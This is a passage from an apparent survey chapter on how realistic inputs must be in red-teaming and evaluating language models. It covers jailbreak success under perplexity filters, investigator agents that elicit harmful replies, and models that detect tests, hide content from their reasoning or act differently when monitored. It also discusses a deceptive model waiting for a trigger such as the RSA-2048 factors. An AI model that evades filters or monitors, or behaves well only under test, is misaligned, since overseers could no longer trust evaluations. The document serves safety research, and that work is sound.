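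It also does not justify ranking models by their robustness to pixel attacks. On On-Manifold ImageNet, the classifier trained on code attacks failed almost completely against pixel attacks, but it withstood code attacks nearly four times as often as the classifier trained on pixel attacks. The simpler problem also remains largely unsolved, according to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), so nobody can yet test whether a full solution would carry over.

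## Realistic inputs in red-teaming language models

A prompt for a language model can be realistic in three ways. It can be fluent, it can be a request a real user might make, and it can put the model in a situation the model treats as real. A prompt can have one of these properties without the others. "hw do i get grout clean" is a likely request, but it isn't fluent. A polished story that ends in a request for weapon designs is fluent, but ordinary users don't send one. An AI agent asked to sort a company's email may receive a plausible request and still notice that every message arrived in the same second, which suggests a test.

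### A perplexity limit on every eight tokens

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Attack developers measure fluency in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose one hard constraint for all attacks. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code. The probability that token w follows token v is then

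P(w | v) = (times w follows v) / (times v occurs)

with 1 added to the count of every pair so that none has zero probability. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and a prompt passes only if every such window satisfies

(1 / (P₁ · P₂ · … · P₇))^(1/7) < 38,276

This limit accepts 99.9 percent of real text. It applies to every short window, so a long prompt can't dilute a burst of gibberish as it could if the limit applied only to the average.

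However, the limit of 38,276 is very loose. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Boreiko and colleagues' tokenizer would have a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the limit. Suppose five of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1 in 100. The other two never occur in the data, but their first tokens each occur a billion times, so each pair has a probability of about 1 in a billion. The window's perplexity is then 10,000, and it passes. If one of the five ordinary pairs were replaced with a third unseen pair of this kind, the perplexity would be 100,000, and the window would fail.

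Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The limit stopped nearly all prompts from PRS and GCG, two attacks that normally ignore fluency. They then adapted every attack to the limit. The table shows average success rates.

| Attack | Original, no limit | Adapted, under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
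| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS was far more successful than AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST under the same limit, even though those three are designed to account for fluency. Dismissing PRS because its usual prompts are gibberish would have meant underestimating the risk.

A tighter limit reduces attack success further, but it would also reject far more harmless text. On Llama 2 7B, the standard limit reduced PRS's success rate from 82 to 63 percent. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the success rate reached about 25 percent at most when the limit accepted only 95 percent of real text.

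Even the loose limit rejects many requests in other languages, though they are no less realistic than the same requests in English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 68.7 percent of the Finnish ones and 29 percent of the German ones, compared with 0.3 percent in English and none in Chinese.

PRS succeeded on 62 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B whether the filter used pair counts or the model's own perplexity, but getting past the second filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter based on the model's own perplexity can make the model seem robust merely because researchers run out of computing time.

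The limit of 38,276 is therefore a test for extreme gibberish and a poor measure of realism. It is easier to defend as a threat model, because an attacker can paste in text that no ordinary user would write, and if a company screens prompts with this filter, any prompt that passes can reach the model.

### What gibberish prompts show

A gibberish prompt can have nearly the same effect as a readable one. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, started from natural prompts and searched for replacements that made the model continue in the same way. For a natural prompt p* and a replacement p, they sampled continuations d₁ to dₙ after p* and minimized

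(1/n) Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

This average estimates a divergence that is zero when the two prompts have exactly the same effect.

They did this for 17 open language models and for a small model they trained on children's stories. For that model, the replacement for "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." was a jumble beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". When they removed one token at a time, the final full stop mattered most in both prompts. In general, a few tokens, often punctuation marks and nouns, had most of the influence. Some of these tokens were related to the original request. The replacement for a request to invent a web address for a book site contained "books" and "URL", and "URL" was its second most influential token.

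The optimized prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Using only a few of a model's activations, simple classifiers could also tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but they did little better than chance at telling two groups of natural prompts apart. The classifiers used activations from the last token, where many optimized prompts have odd punctuation, which may partly explain the high accuracy.

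Melamed, McCabe and Huang expected optimized prompts to depend more than natural ones on the activations that distinguished the two. They set those activations to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, the tokens changed about as much for natural prompts as for optimized ones. A difference in activations is therefore weak evidence that gibberish prompts work through a separate mechanism.

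It is also risky to interpret an optimized prompt by converting it into the nearest readable text. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors that a model receives in place of the vectors for real tokens. To turn one into text, they replaced each vector with the token that matched it best. They then looked for prompts that would solve a task but turn into an unrelated text of their choice, by minimizing

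task loss + γ · (squared distance from the chosen text's vectors) / L

where L is the number of tokens and γ, the penalty weight, was 0.01.

The experiments used 62 unrelated texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. When GPT-2 Large classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy was 91.9 percent with prompts trained with the penalty and 92.4 percent with prompts trained without it. The readable versions of the penalized prompts shared 98 percent of their words with the unrelated texts. Across five tasks, the overlap was usually at least 94 percent, and the relative drop in accuracy was less than 2 percent.

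This is possible because projection replaces each vector with the token it matches best, so many different vectors become the same token, even though the model can respond to them very differently. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker for prompts of only four tokens. Khashabi and colleagues chose the misleading texts on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary search ends on one. But a researcher who projects an optimized prompt onto real tokens still has to run the resulting text through the model, because the effect may come only from the original vectors.

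### Sampling by naturalness and effect

A search can also draw prompts from a learned distribution that favours natural ones. For a prompt x and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor is the prompt's naturalness, measured by its probability under a language model. The second is the probability that the prompt produces the response. Zhou and colleagues sampled images in a similar way instead of searching for the highest point.

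Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, used this approach to recover trivia questions from their answers. Their method starts with a question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers. It repeatedly proposes a small edit and accepts the edited question x′ with probability

min(1, π(x′)Q(x | x′) / (π(x)Q(x′ | x)))

where π(x) = P(x) · P(y | x) and Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing the edit from x to x′. Suppose an edit makes the answer three times as likely but the question ten times less natural. If the edit and its reversal are equally likely proposals, the method accepts it 30 percent of the time. Over many steps, questions appear in proportion to π.

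BayesPrompt was tested on 371 questions with a small Llama model. Its sampled questions were closer to real questions in naturalness than those from three optimization methods, and they made the answers only slightly less likely than the real questions did. When a language model judged which method gave the most plausible question and answer, it chose BayesPrompt 329 times and the others 23, 13 and 6 times. This judgment was relative, and BayesPrompt's questions could still be awkward. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", one sampled question was "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century".

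BayesPrompt also had the advantage of starting from a written question in that comparison, while the other methods started from random tokens. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave the other methods the same kind of start, GCG with a naturalness penalty became broadly comparable to BayesPrompt in both naturalness and effect, although BayesPrompt stayed slightly ahead. Much of BayesPrompt's lead in the judge's ratings may therefore come from the starting question.

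*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), avoids running a new search for every response. They train one language model, the investigator, to write prompts for any target response it receives. Training maximizes

E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ · H(q) + β₂ · E[log P(x)]

where q is the investigator's distribution over prompts. The first term rewards effect, the second rewards variety through the entropy H, and the third rewards fluency. The ideal solution is

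q(x | y) ∝ P(x)^(β₂/β₁) · P(y | x)^(1/β₁)

When both weights equal 1, this is the distribution given by Bayes' rule. But in their test on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, which gives P(x)^(1/6) · P(y | x)^(5/3).

These weights greatly reduce the importance of naturalness. Suppose prompt A is 1,000 times as natural as prompt B but only a tenth as effective. Bayes' rule favours A by 100 to 1, but the weights used in the test favour B by about 15 to 1. Training only approximates the ideal solution, and the investigator starts as an ordinary language model, so its prompts are more fluent than the formula implies. But Li and colleagues also drew 25 prompts for each target and kept the most effective one, which favours effectiveness even more.

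In the web-text test, the first round of training produced an investigator that mostly asked the model to repeat the target text. The variety term solved this problem in later rounds by penalizing prompts like those already found, and the combined investigator had an entropy of 1.43, up from 0.40.

On a standard set of 50 harmful requests, the investigator succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B every time. The same prompts, which had not been optimized against any other model, worked on 98 percent of the requests for Llama 3.3 70B and 26 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator was first trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100 percent on Llama 3.1 8B but fell to 88 percent on Llama 3.3 70B and to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

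An earlier suspicion was that WildChat might help because it could contain attacks written by people. Such attacks are realistic in the sense that real users sent them, but they are not ordinary requests. A prior learned from chat records treats both attacks and ordinary requests as natural unless someone separates them.

Sampling rare behaviour accurately still takes a lot of compute. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to reproduce a small model's rare responses to a fixed prompt in their natural proportions, for behaviours that occurred in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 responses. It measured realism by the KL divergence of the sampler's responses from true responses that show the behaviour. In one comparison, a sampler that used selected system prompts took about 19,000 runs of the model to build and scored 25.2, which means its responses were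 typically about 10¹¹ times likelier under the sampler than they should have been. Fine-tuning on true samples reduced the score to 4.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 74, but took 3.7 million runs. No method was accurate with little compute. Xun and colleagues expect that methods which fail this simple test will struggle in harder settings, such as sampling prompts and responses together.

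### Searching among requests that users might make

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the non-profit research lab Transluce used investigators to look for harmful responses to everyday requests. Such a search is difficult when the behaviour is rare. If a prompt elicits the behaviour in 1 of 1,000 responses, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 samples will contain none, so a sample of that size usually can't distinguish the prompt from one that never elicits it.

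Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, solves this with a second model that writes responses likely to show the behaviour. Let r be a judge's score on a logarithmic scale, with 0 for a clear case and very negative values when the behaviour is absent. For a prompt x, let p(y | x) be the probability of response y under the model being tested, and q(y | x) its probability under the second model. Then

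log E_p[eʳ] ≥ E_q[r + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The left side is the logarithm of how often and how strongly the tested model shows the behaviour. The right side is never larger than the left, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses this lower bound as a training reward.

Suppose two responses show the behaviour clearly, with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0004, so the true rate is 0.1 percent. If the second model writes each of them half the time, the bound is log 0.00098, which corresponds to a rate of 0.098 percent. Two samples can give an estimate close to the true rate, and a prompt that raises the rate slightly gets a slightly higher reward.

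The correction prevents the search from scoring well on responses that the tested model would almost never give. It does not measure how likely anyone is to send the prompt, so something else has to make the prompt realistic. Transluce trained its investigators to write realistic requests in natural language. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The models tested included Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

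The search can still fail for reasons unrelated to the tested model. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, investigator models trained with this reward on a single harmful behaviour often kept refusing to write any test prompts, so their low success rates are not evidence that the tested models were safe.

The later project *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) documents more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each triggered by a single prompt. One user described hours of scrubbing kitchen tiles and asked for a good grout cleaner, and the model Inkling recommended one and then made a sexual advance. Another asked for a meaningful ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and Nemotron 3 Ultra replied with instructions for self-harm. Some behaviours appeared in 1 percent of responses to their prompt and others nearly every time.

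These prompts are good evidence that a search can find serious failures without gibberish or obvious attacks, but some are more realistic than others. A question about a lifeboat dilemma, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian, was formatted with markup tags that a developer might use but few people would type into a chat.

The search also exploited errors in the judge. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People reviewed what the search had found, and Chowdhury and colleagues revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels. A judge of realism would need to be checked and revised in the same way.

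Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming instead searches for categories of requests that often lead a model to violate a principle of its character, because prompts found by optimization are unlikely to appear in the same form in real use. A category such as "questions about cleaning products from tired users" covers many wordings, so a failure across it depends less on one odd phrase. Neither approach measures how common failures will be in real use, because, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, red-teaming shifts the mix of prompts towards those that cause failures.

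### Realism in simulated scenarios

An AI agent may read files, use tools and work through dozens of steps, so testing its behaviour requires a whole simulated environment. Anthropic builds such tests with Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models in simulated multi-turn conversations. Researchers think of a situation where a failure would plausibly do harm, write it as a simulated deployment and run it against a model. They read the transcripts and report those with compelling evidence of harmful behaviour.

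Reading transcripts after the search works as a rejection step, because a reviewer can discard an unrealistic transcript however badly the model behaved in it. A tool could also penalize low realism scores. Suppose a judge rates both misbehaviour and realism from 1 to 10. One transcript gets 10 for misbehaviour and 3 for realism, and another gets 7 and 8. A rule that requires at least 6 for realism keeps only the second. A penalty of λ for each point of realism below 10 gives the first a total of 10 − 7λ and the second 7 − 2λ, so the second wins only if λ is above 0.6. With a weaker penalty, the search will favour worse behaviour in a less realistic scenario.

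Rejection suits inputs with clear faults, such as a tool that returns a file it has just deleted, while a penalty works better for differences of degree, such as a user who explains a little too much.

The timing of the check matters here, as it did for loan applications. If each turn of a simulated conversation has a 95 percent chance of being realistic, independently of the others, only 36 percent of 20-turn conversations will contain no unrealistic turn. A filter at the end throws away the other 64 percent. Checking each turn before the tested model sees it, and rewriting those that fail, would save most of the work that went into those conversations. It also prevents one odd message from affecting everything the model does afterwards.

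Anthropic's Bloom generates scenarios automatically and reports the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of a behaviour. Convincing and clumsy scenarios count equally in that figure, so a high rate of misbehaviour does not by itself show that the scenarios were convincing.

*BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing pipeline that builds on Bloom, looks for rare misbehaviour that is on-policy, meaning that the tested model could plausibly produce it by itself. This protects against responses that the auditing method has forced, but the situation that prompts an on-policy response can still be artificial.

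### Models that suspect a test

The tested model may notice flaws that a human reviewer misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test even when every sentence in it is fluent.

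A model that mentions a test in passing and then dismisses the idea would count towards the 96 percent, as would one that is certain it is being tested. The figure therefore shows that the idea of a test nearly always came up in these scenarios, but not how often the model believed it or acted on it.

AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Monitoring differs from testing because a company can also monitor real work. A model that behaves well only when monitored may therefore do so even in a scenario it believes is real.

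Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, the overall rate will be

0.96 · 1% + 0.04 · 10% = 1.36%

The measured rate is then about a seventh of the rate in runs where the model doesn't suspect a test. If the model suspected a test in half the runs, the measured rate would be 5.5 percent. Two models that behave the same in real use can therefore get very different results because one is better at recognizing tests.

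Discarding every run in which the model voices suspicion of being tested would leave only 40 of the 1,000 runs in this example, and those 40 may be unrepresentative. Suspicion is probably more common in scenarios with an obvious temptation to misbehave, so the filter would mostly keep scenarios without one. A penalty on voiced suspicion keeps more runs, but it can steer the search toward scenarios in which the model suspects a test without writing it down.

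This matters in practice because researchers usually learn that a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning. 凤凰网 also reports AISI's finding that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no data on how often models do it in ordinary use. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model believes the scenario is real.

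A more direct check is to fix one giveaway at a time and rerun the scenario. In the email example, a researcher could spread the timestamps over several weeks and change nothing else. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the first version probably made the model look safer than it is. If nothing changes, the timestamps did not matter, but the model may have detected another giveaway. When a model suspects a test, good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because it could come from good values or from an attempt to pass. Bad behaviour is still ambiguous, since the model may be playing along with what it takes to be a game.

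## How realistic an input must be to support a claim

Researchers have to state their claim before they can judge whether an optimized input is realistic enough to support it. Suppose a search finds a jumble of word fragments that gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. The jumble proves that the chatbot can give the explanation, but not that any customer will ever receive it.

| Claim | Inputs that count | Sound inference | Unsound inference |
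|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | Any input that does not supply the answer | A gibberish prompt gets correct instructions, so the model can produce them | The model repeats instructions from the prompt, so it knew them |
| This unit detects that | Natural inputs with and without the pattern | Covering wings in photographs lowers the activation more than covering other parts, so the unit responds to wings | The optimized picture shows wings, so the unit detects wings |
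| This will happen in use | Inputs in the proportions in which users send them | The model fails on 30 of 10,000 randomly sampled requests, so about 0.3 percent of similar requests will fail | A search found a fluent prompt that fails, so users will run into the failure |
| No allowed input causes this | Every input the rule allows, however rare | One allowed input causes it, so the claim is false | A thousand searches found no such input, so the claim is true |
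| Model A is safer than model B | The same realistic inputs for both models | A fails a tenth as often as B on the same sample of requests, so it is safer for such requests | Prompts optimized against B work less well on A, so A is safer |

A capability claim needs only one input, which can be gibberish as long as the answer comes from the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots would reveal how to make dangerous substances, and discarded every query that already contained the key word of the answer. A search can also find the answer by luck, without the prompt containing it. If it tries a million prompts and keeps any that produces a particular six-digit code, it has a 63 percent chance of success even if the model guesses at random. Trying the winning prompt on a new question would expose this.

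The claim that a unit detects wings is about both the inputs it responds to and the inputs it doesn't, so the evidence has to include both. An optimized picture can suggest a hypothesis to test. Comparing how the network processes that picture with how it processes real photographs can cast doubt on the hypothesis but can't confirm it.

For the claim that no allowed input causes a failure, an input counts as realistic if and only if it satisfies the rule that defines allowed inputs. Any such input that causes a failure refutes the claim, however unlikely the input is. Establishing the claim requires a proof or a check of every allowed input.

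Comparing two models requires the same inputs and the same definition of failure. Suppose model A gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and gibberish 9 percent of the time, while model B does each 2 percent of the time. B fails twice as often if only harmful answers count, but A fails 2.5 times as often if gibberish counts too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports this kind of shift in an experiment with 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model. Models with similar scores on broad categories could also differ about tenfold in how often they failed. A model that more often classifies its input as a likely test can also look safer. Hardening a model against an unrealistic attack helps in some domains but not in others.

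### From one prompt to a number of failures

Whether a failure will happen in use depends on how often people send the inputs that cause it:

expected failures per day = N · Σ P(x) · r(x)

Here N is the number of requests per day, P(x) is the probability that a request is exactly x, and r(x) is the share of responses to x that show the failure.

Suppose that a model receives a billion requests a day and always fails on one particular prompt, which has a 10⁻¹² probability of appearing in any given request. The model will receive that prompt about once every 1,000 days. If the prompt has a million equally likely variants that also cause the failure, their combined probability is 10⁻⁶, and the model will fail about 1,000 times a day. The search may have returned the same prompt in both cases, so we can't infer much about how often the model fails from one found input without counting the similar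 inputs that also cause the failure.

A language model gives a probability of 10⁻¹² to a twelve-token text with a perplexity of 10, and most texts of that length are much less probable. Ordinary text has a perplexity of about 40, which makes the probability of twelve tokens about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. At a billion requests a day, a particular text with that probability would arrive about once in 46 million years. Most long requests will never recur word for word, although people keep making the same kinds of request.

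Researchers can count the neighbours by combining usage records with rewordings of the prompt. Suppose 50 of 10 million recorded requests ask how to clean grout. At a billion requests a day, that would be 5,000 a day. If 90 percent of rewordings can trigger the failure, and each does so in 1 percent of responses, the model will fail about 45 times a day. If only one rewording in 1,000 can trigger it, at the same 1 percent rate, the model will fail about once in 20 days.

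Testing a random sample of requests is simpler but misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a system that handles a billion requests daily. For this reason, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that developers never observed to become prominent in use.

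### Importance sampling

A search can produce a frequency estimate if researchers know how strongly it favours each input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure common and then corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution p:

P(failure) = average over x from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, otherwise 0 ]

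Suppose half the inputs from q cause the failure, and each of these is 500,000 times as likely under q as under p. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000002, and the estimated failure rate under p is half of that, or one in a million.

Wu and Hilton tested this on small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, drawn independently from eight distributions such as English words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

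One method raises the probability of each input token separately, according to its average effect on the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. It samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)

where s is the target token's score and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. This is the same exponential tilting that Zhou and colleagues use for images, and the proposed edits come from an adaptation of Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

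Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that do not search for failures. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token.

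The loss for an estimate p̂ of a true probability p is p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table shows average losses, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
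| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On a second measure, squared error on a logarithmic scale, the random walk's estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the single guess. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which nobody would have for a real failure.

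Any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if researchers can calculate p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is the probability that the method produces it. An ordinary greedy search can't provide this ratio, because it returns its best prompt without q(x). Calculating p(x) is also difficult, because nobody has a formula for what users send. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model in place of p, which would make the estimate depend on how well that model imitates users.

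An estimate can also be far too low if q misses some of the ways to fail, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, but q produces the second only once in 10,000 samples. With 1,000 samples per run, about nine runs in ten will miss the second failure and give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true rate. Most of the others will give about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the true rate.

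That paper estimates how often a model fails in response to a fixed prompt, so it measures r(x) but not P(x). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate q by sampling only from the original model. The method uses the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished responses are likely to end in the failure, and allocates more samples to those. On safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

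*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that Quadratic Logit Decomposition can bias the estimate because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent when it has only made them uncorrelated.

### Extrapolating from sampled queries

Jones and colleagues don't need a formula for p because they start from a sample of queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the share of its responses that show the behaviour. Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour.

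To forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set, they convert each probability p into the score ψ = −log(−log p). If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

where a is negative. (The paper prints the second formula with the wrong sign for b.) They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, in which the largest values from many distributions approach a form called the Gumbel distribution.

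Under the formula, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is 2.67 for one query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2 percent, and 1.78 for one in 100,000, or about 1.7 percent.

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

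| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of 10, some of the others must have been very far off. The Gumbel method underestimated the value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. This difference matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

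Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or key word. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated whole responses with Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The method predicted 75 percent of the cases in which a later query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but no query in the initial sample did.

The samples and the larger sets always came from the same source, and the larger sets were at most 1,000 times as large. So the results are good evidence that researchers can extrapolate to more queries of the same kind, but they don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model. Researchers also can't add optimized queries to the sample, because these would probably supply the ten highest scores, and the forecast would then reflect the search rather than the source of the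 sample.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can find behaviour too rare to ever occur in use. Extrapolation, by contrast, can miss behaviour that does occur. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular signal, its responses to other queries may not reveal this.

### Inputs that nobody can write down

Even an unlimited search over prompts would be hopeless for some signals. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger considers a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training but intends to act differently in use. It could wait for the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't put them in a prompt because nobody is known to have found them. In late November 2026, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone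 had cracked RSA-2048, but there was no public evidence of this (Paganini, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, 2026).

Hubinger's other example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; no proof was known at the time. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced one in November 2026, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. A model that misbehaves only once such a proof appears could have passed every earlier test.

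Paul Christiano's proposed solution is to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. Such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. Christiano requires that it still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists.

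Hubinger adds the probability that the situation will occur. For a description α, the training penalty is

P(α) · P(misbehaviour | α)

where both probabilities refer to inputs in deployment. If one input in a billion will contain the factors and the model would then misbehave 90 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. On a logarithmic scale, this is a target score with a soft penalty for unrealism and a penalty weight of 1. A broad description also covers all its variants at once, so nobody has to count them separately.

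Estimating the second probability requires looking inside the model. Suppose an auditor finds a part of the network that multiplies two numbers from the input, compares the result with RSA-2048 and switches off the model's refusals if they match. The auditor has good evidence that a dangerous input exists but can't write it. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so the factors certainly exist. If the trigger were a proof of the Riemann hypothesis instead, the auditor couldn't have been certain before 2026 that such an input existed.

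Wu and Hilton give a simpler case in which a probability can be estimated without finding an input. A model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit code produces any given code with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the hash as random is enough to estimate the probability.

The most serious objection to relaxed adversarial training is that the tools it relies on for understanding models may not be good enough. Hubinger proposes that an amplified version of the model, such as the model working with people, should judge the original, since the amplified version should recognize any signal that would change the original's behavior. But a deceptive model might also deceive when it acts as the judge. Hubinger's answer is to use people and earlier versions of the model that those people trust, and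 to start before the model becomes deceptive. This helps only if the checks catch the first signs of deception.

Training against the checks could also make them less useful. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's work, quotes his warning that repeated selection might leave only the failures people can't understand.

Pseudo-inputs can be unrealistic. A model might misbehave on "a message that proves every rule is mistaken", but such a message may not be possible. Latent adversarial training, a related method that searches over a model's internal activations instead of its inputs, has the same problem because it may find activations that no real input produces.

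These objections make a pseudo-input weaker evidence than an input someone can run. Researchers could test the tools by multiplying two secret primes, training a model to misbehave when given those primes, and asking auditors to find the trigger from only the product and the network. Until auditors reliably pass such tests, a suspicious pseudo-input is a good reason to investigate or restrict a model, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

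### A reporting standard

Readers can judge what an optimized input supports if researchers do five things:

1. **State the claim and the realism rule before the search.** The rule includes the measure, the limit or penalty weight, and the number of runs, so that nobody can tune them to the results.
2. **Show the whole trade-off curve.** The curve should combine several runs, because any one of them may have been unlucky.
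3. **Compare with the best natural inputs.** If real examples raise the target score just as much, the optimized input may add little. If only gibberish beats them, the extra score is a fact about gibberish.
4. **Check realism with a measure the search did not use.** A search exploits the errors of its own measure. If researchers repeat the search until the result passes the second check, that check becomes part of the search too.
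5. **Test natural variants.** Someone who hasn't seen the scores should write them, and the report should include those that did not cause the behaviour. If none of 300 randomly chosen variants causes it, the share that would is probably below 1 percent.

To refute the claim that no allowed input causes a failure, researchers need only the rule that defines allowed inputs and one input that obeys it and causes a failure. To support a claim about how often failures occur, they need all five, along with data on what users send.

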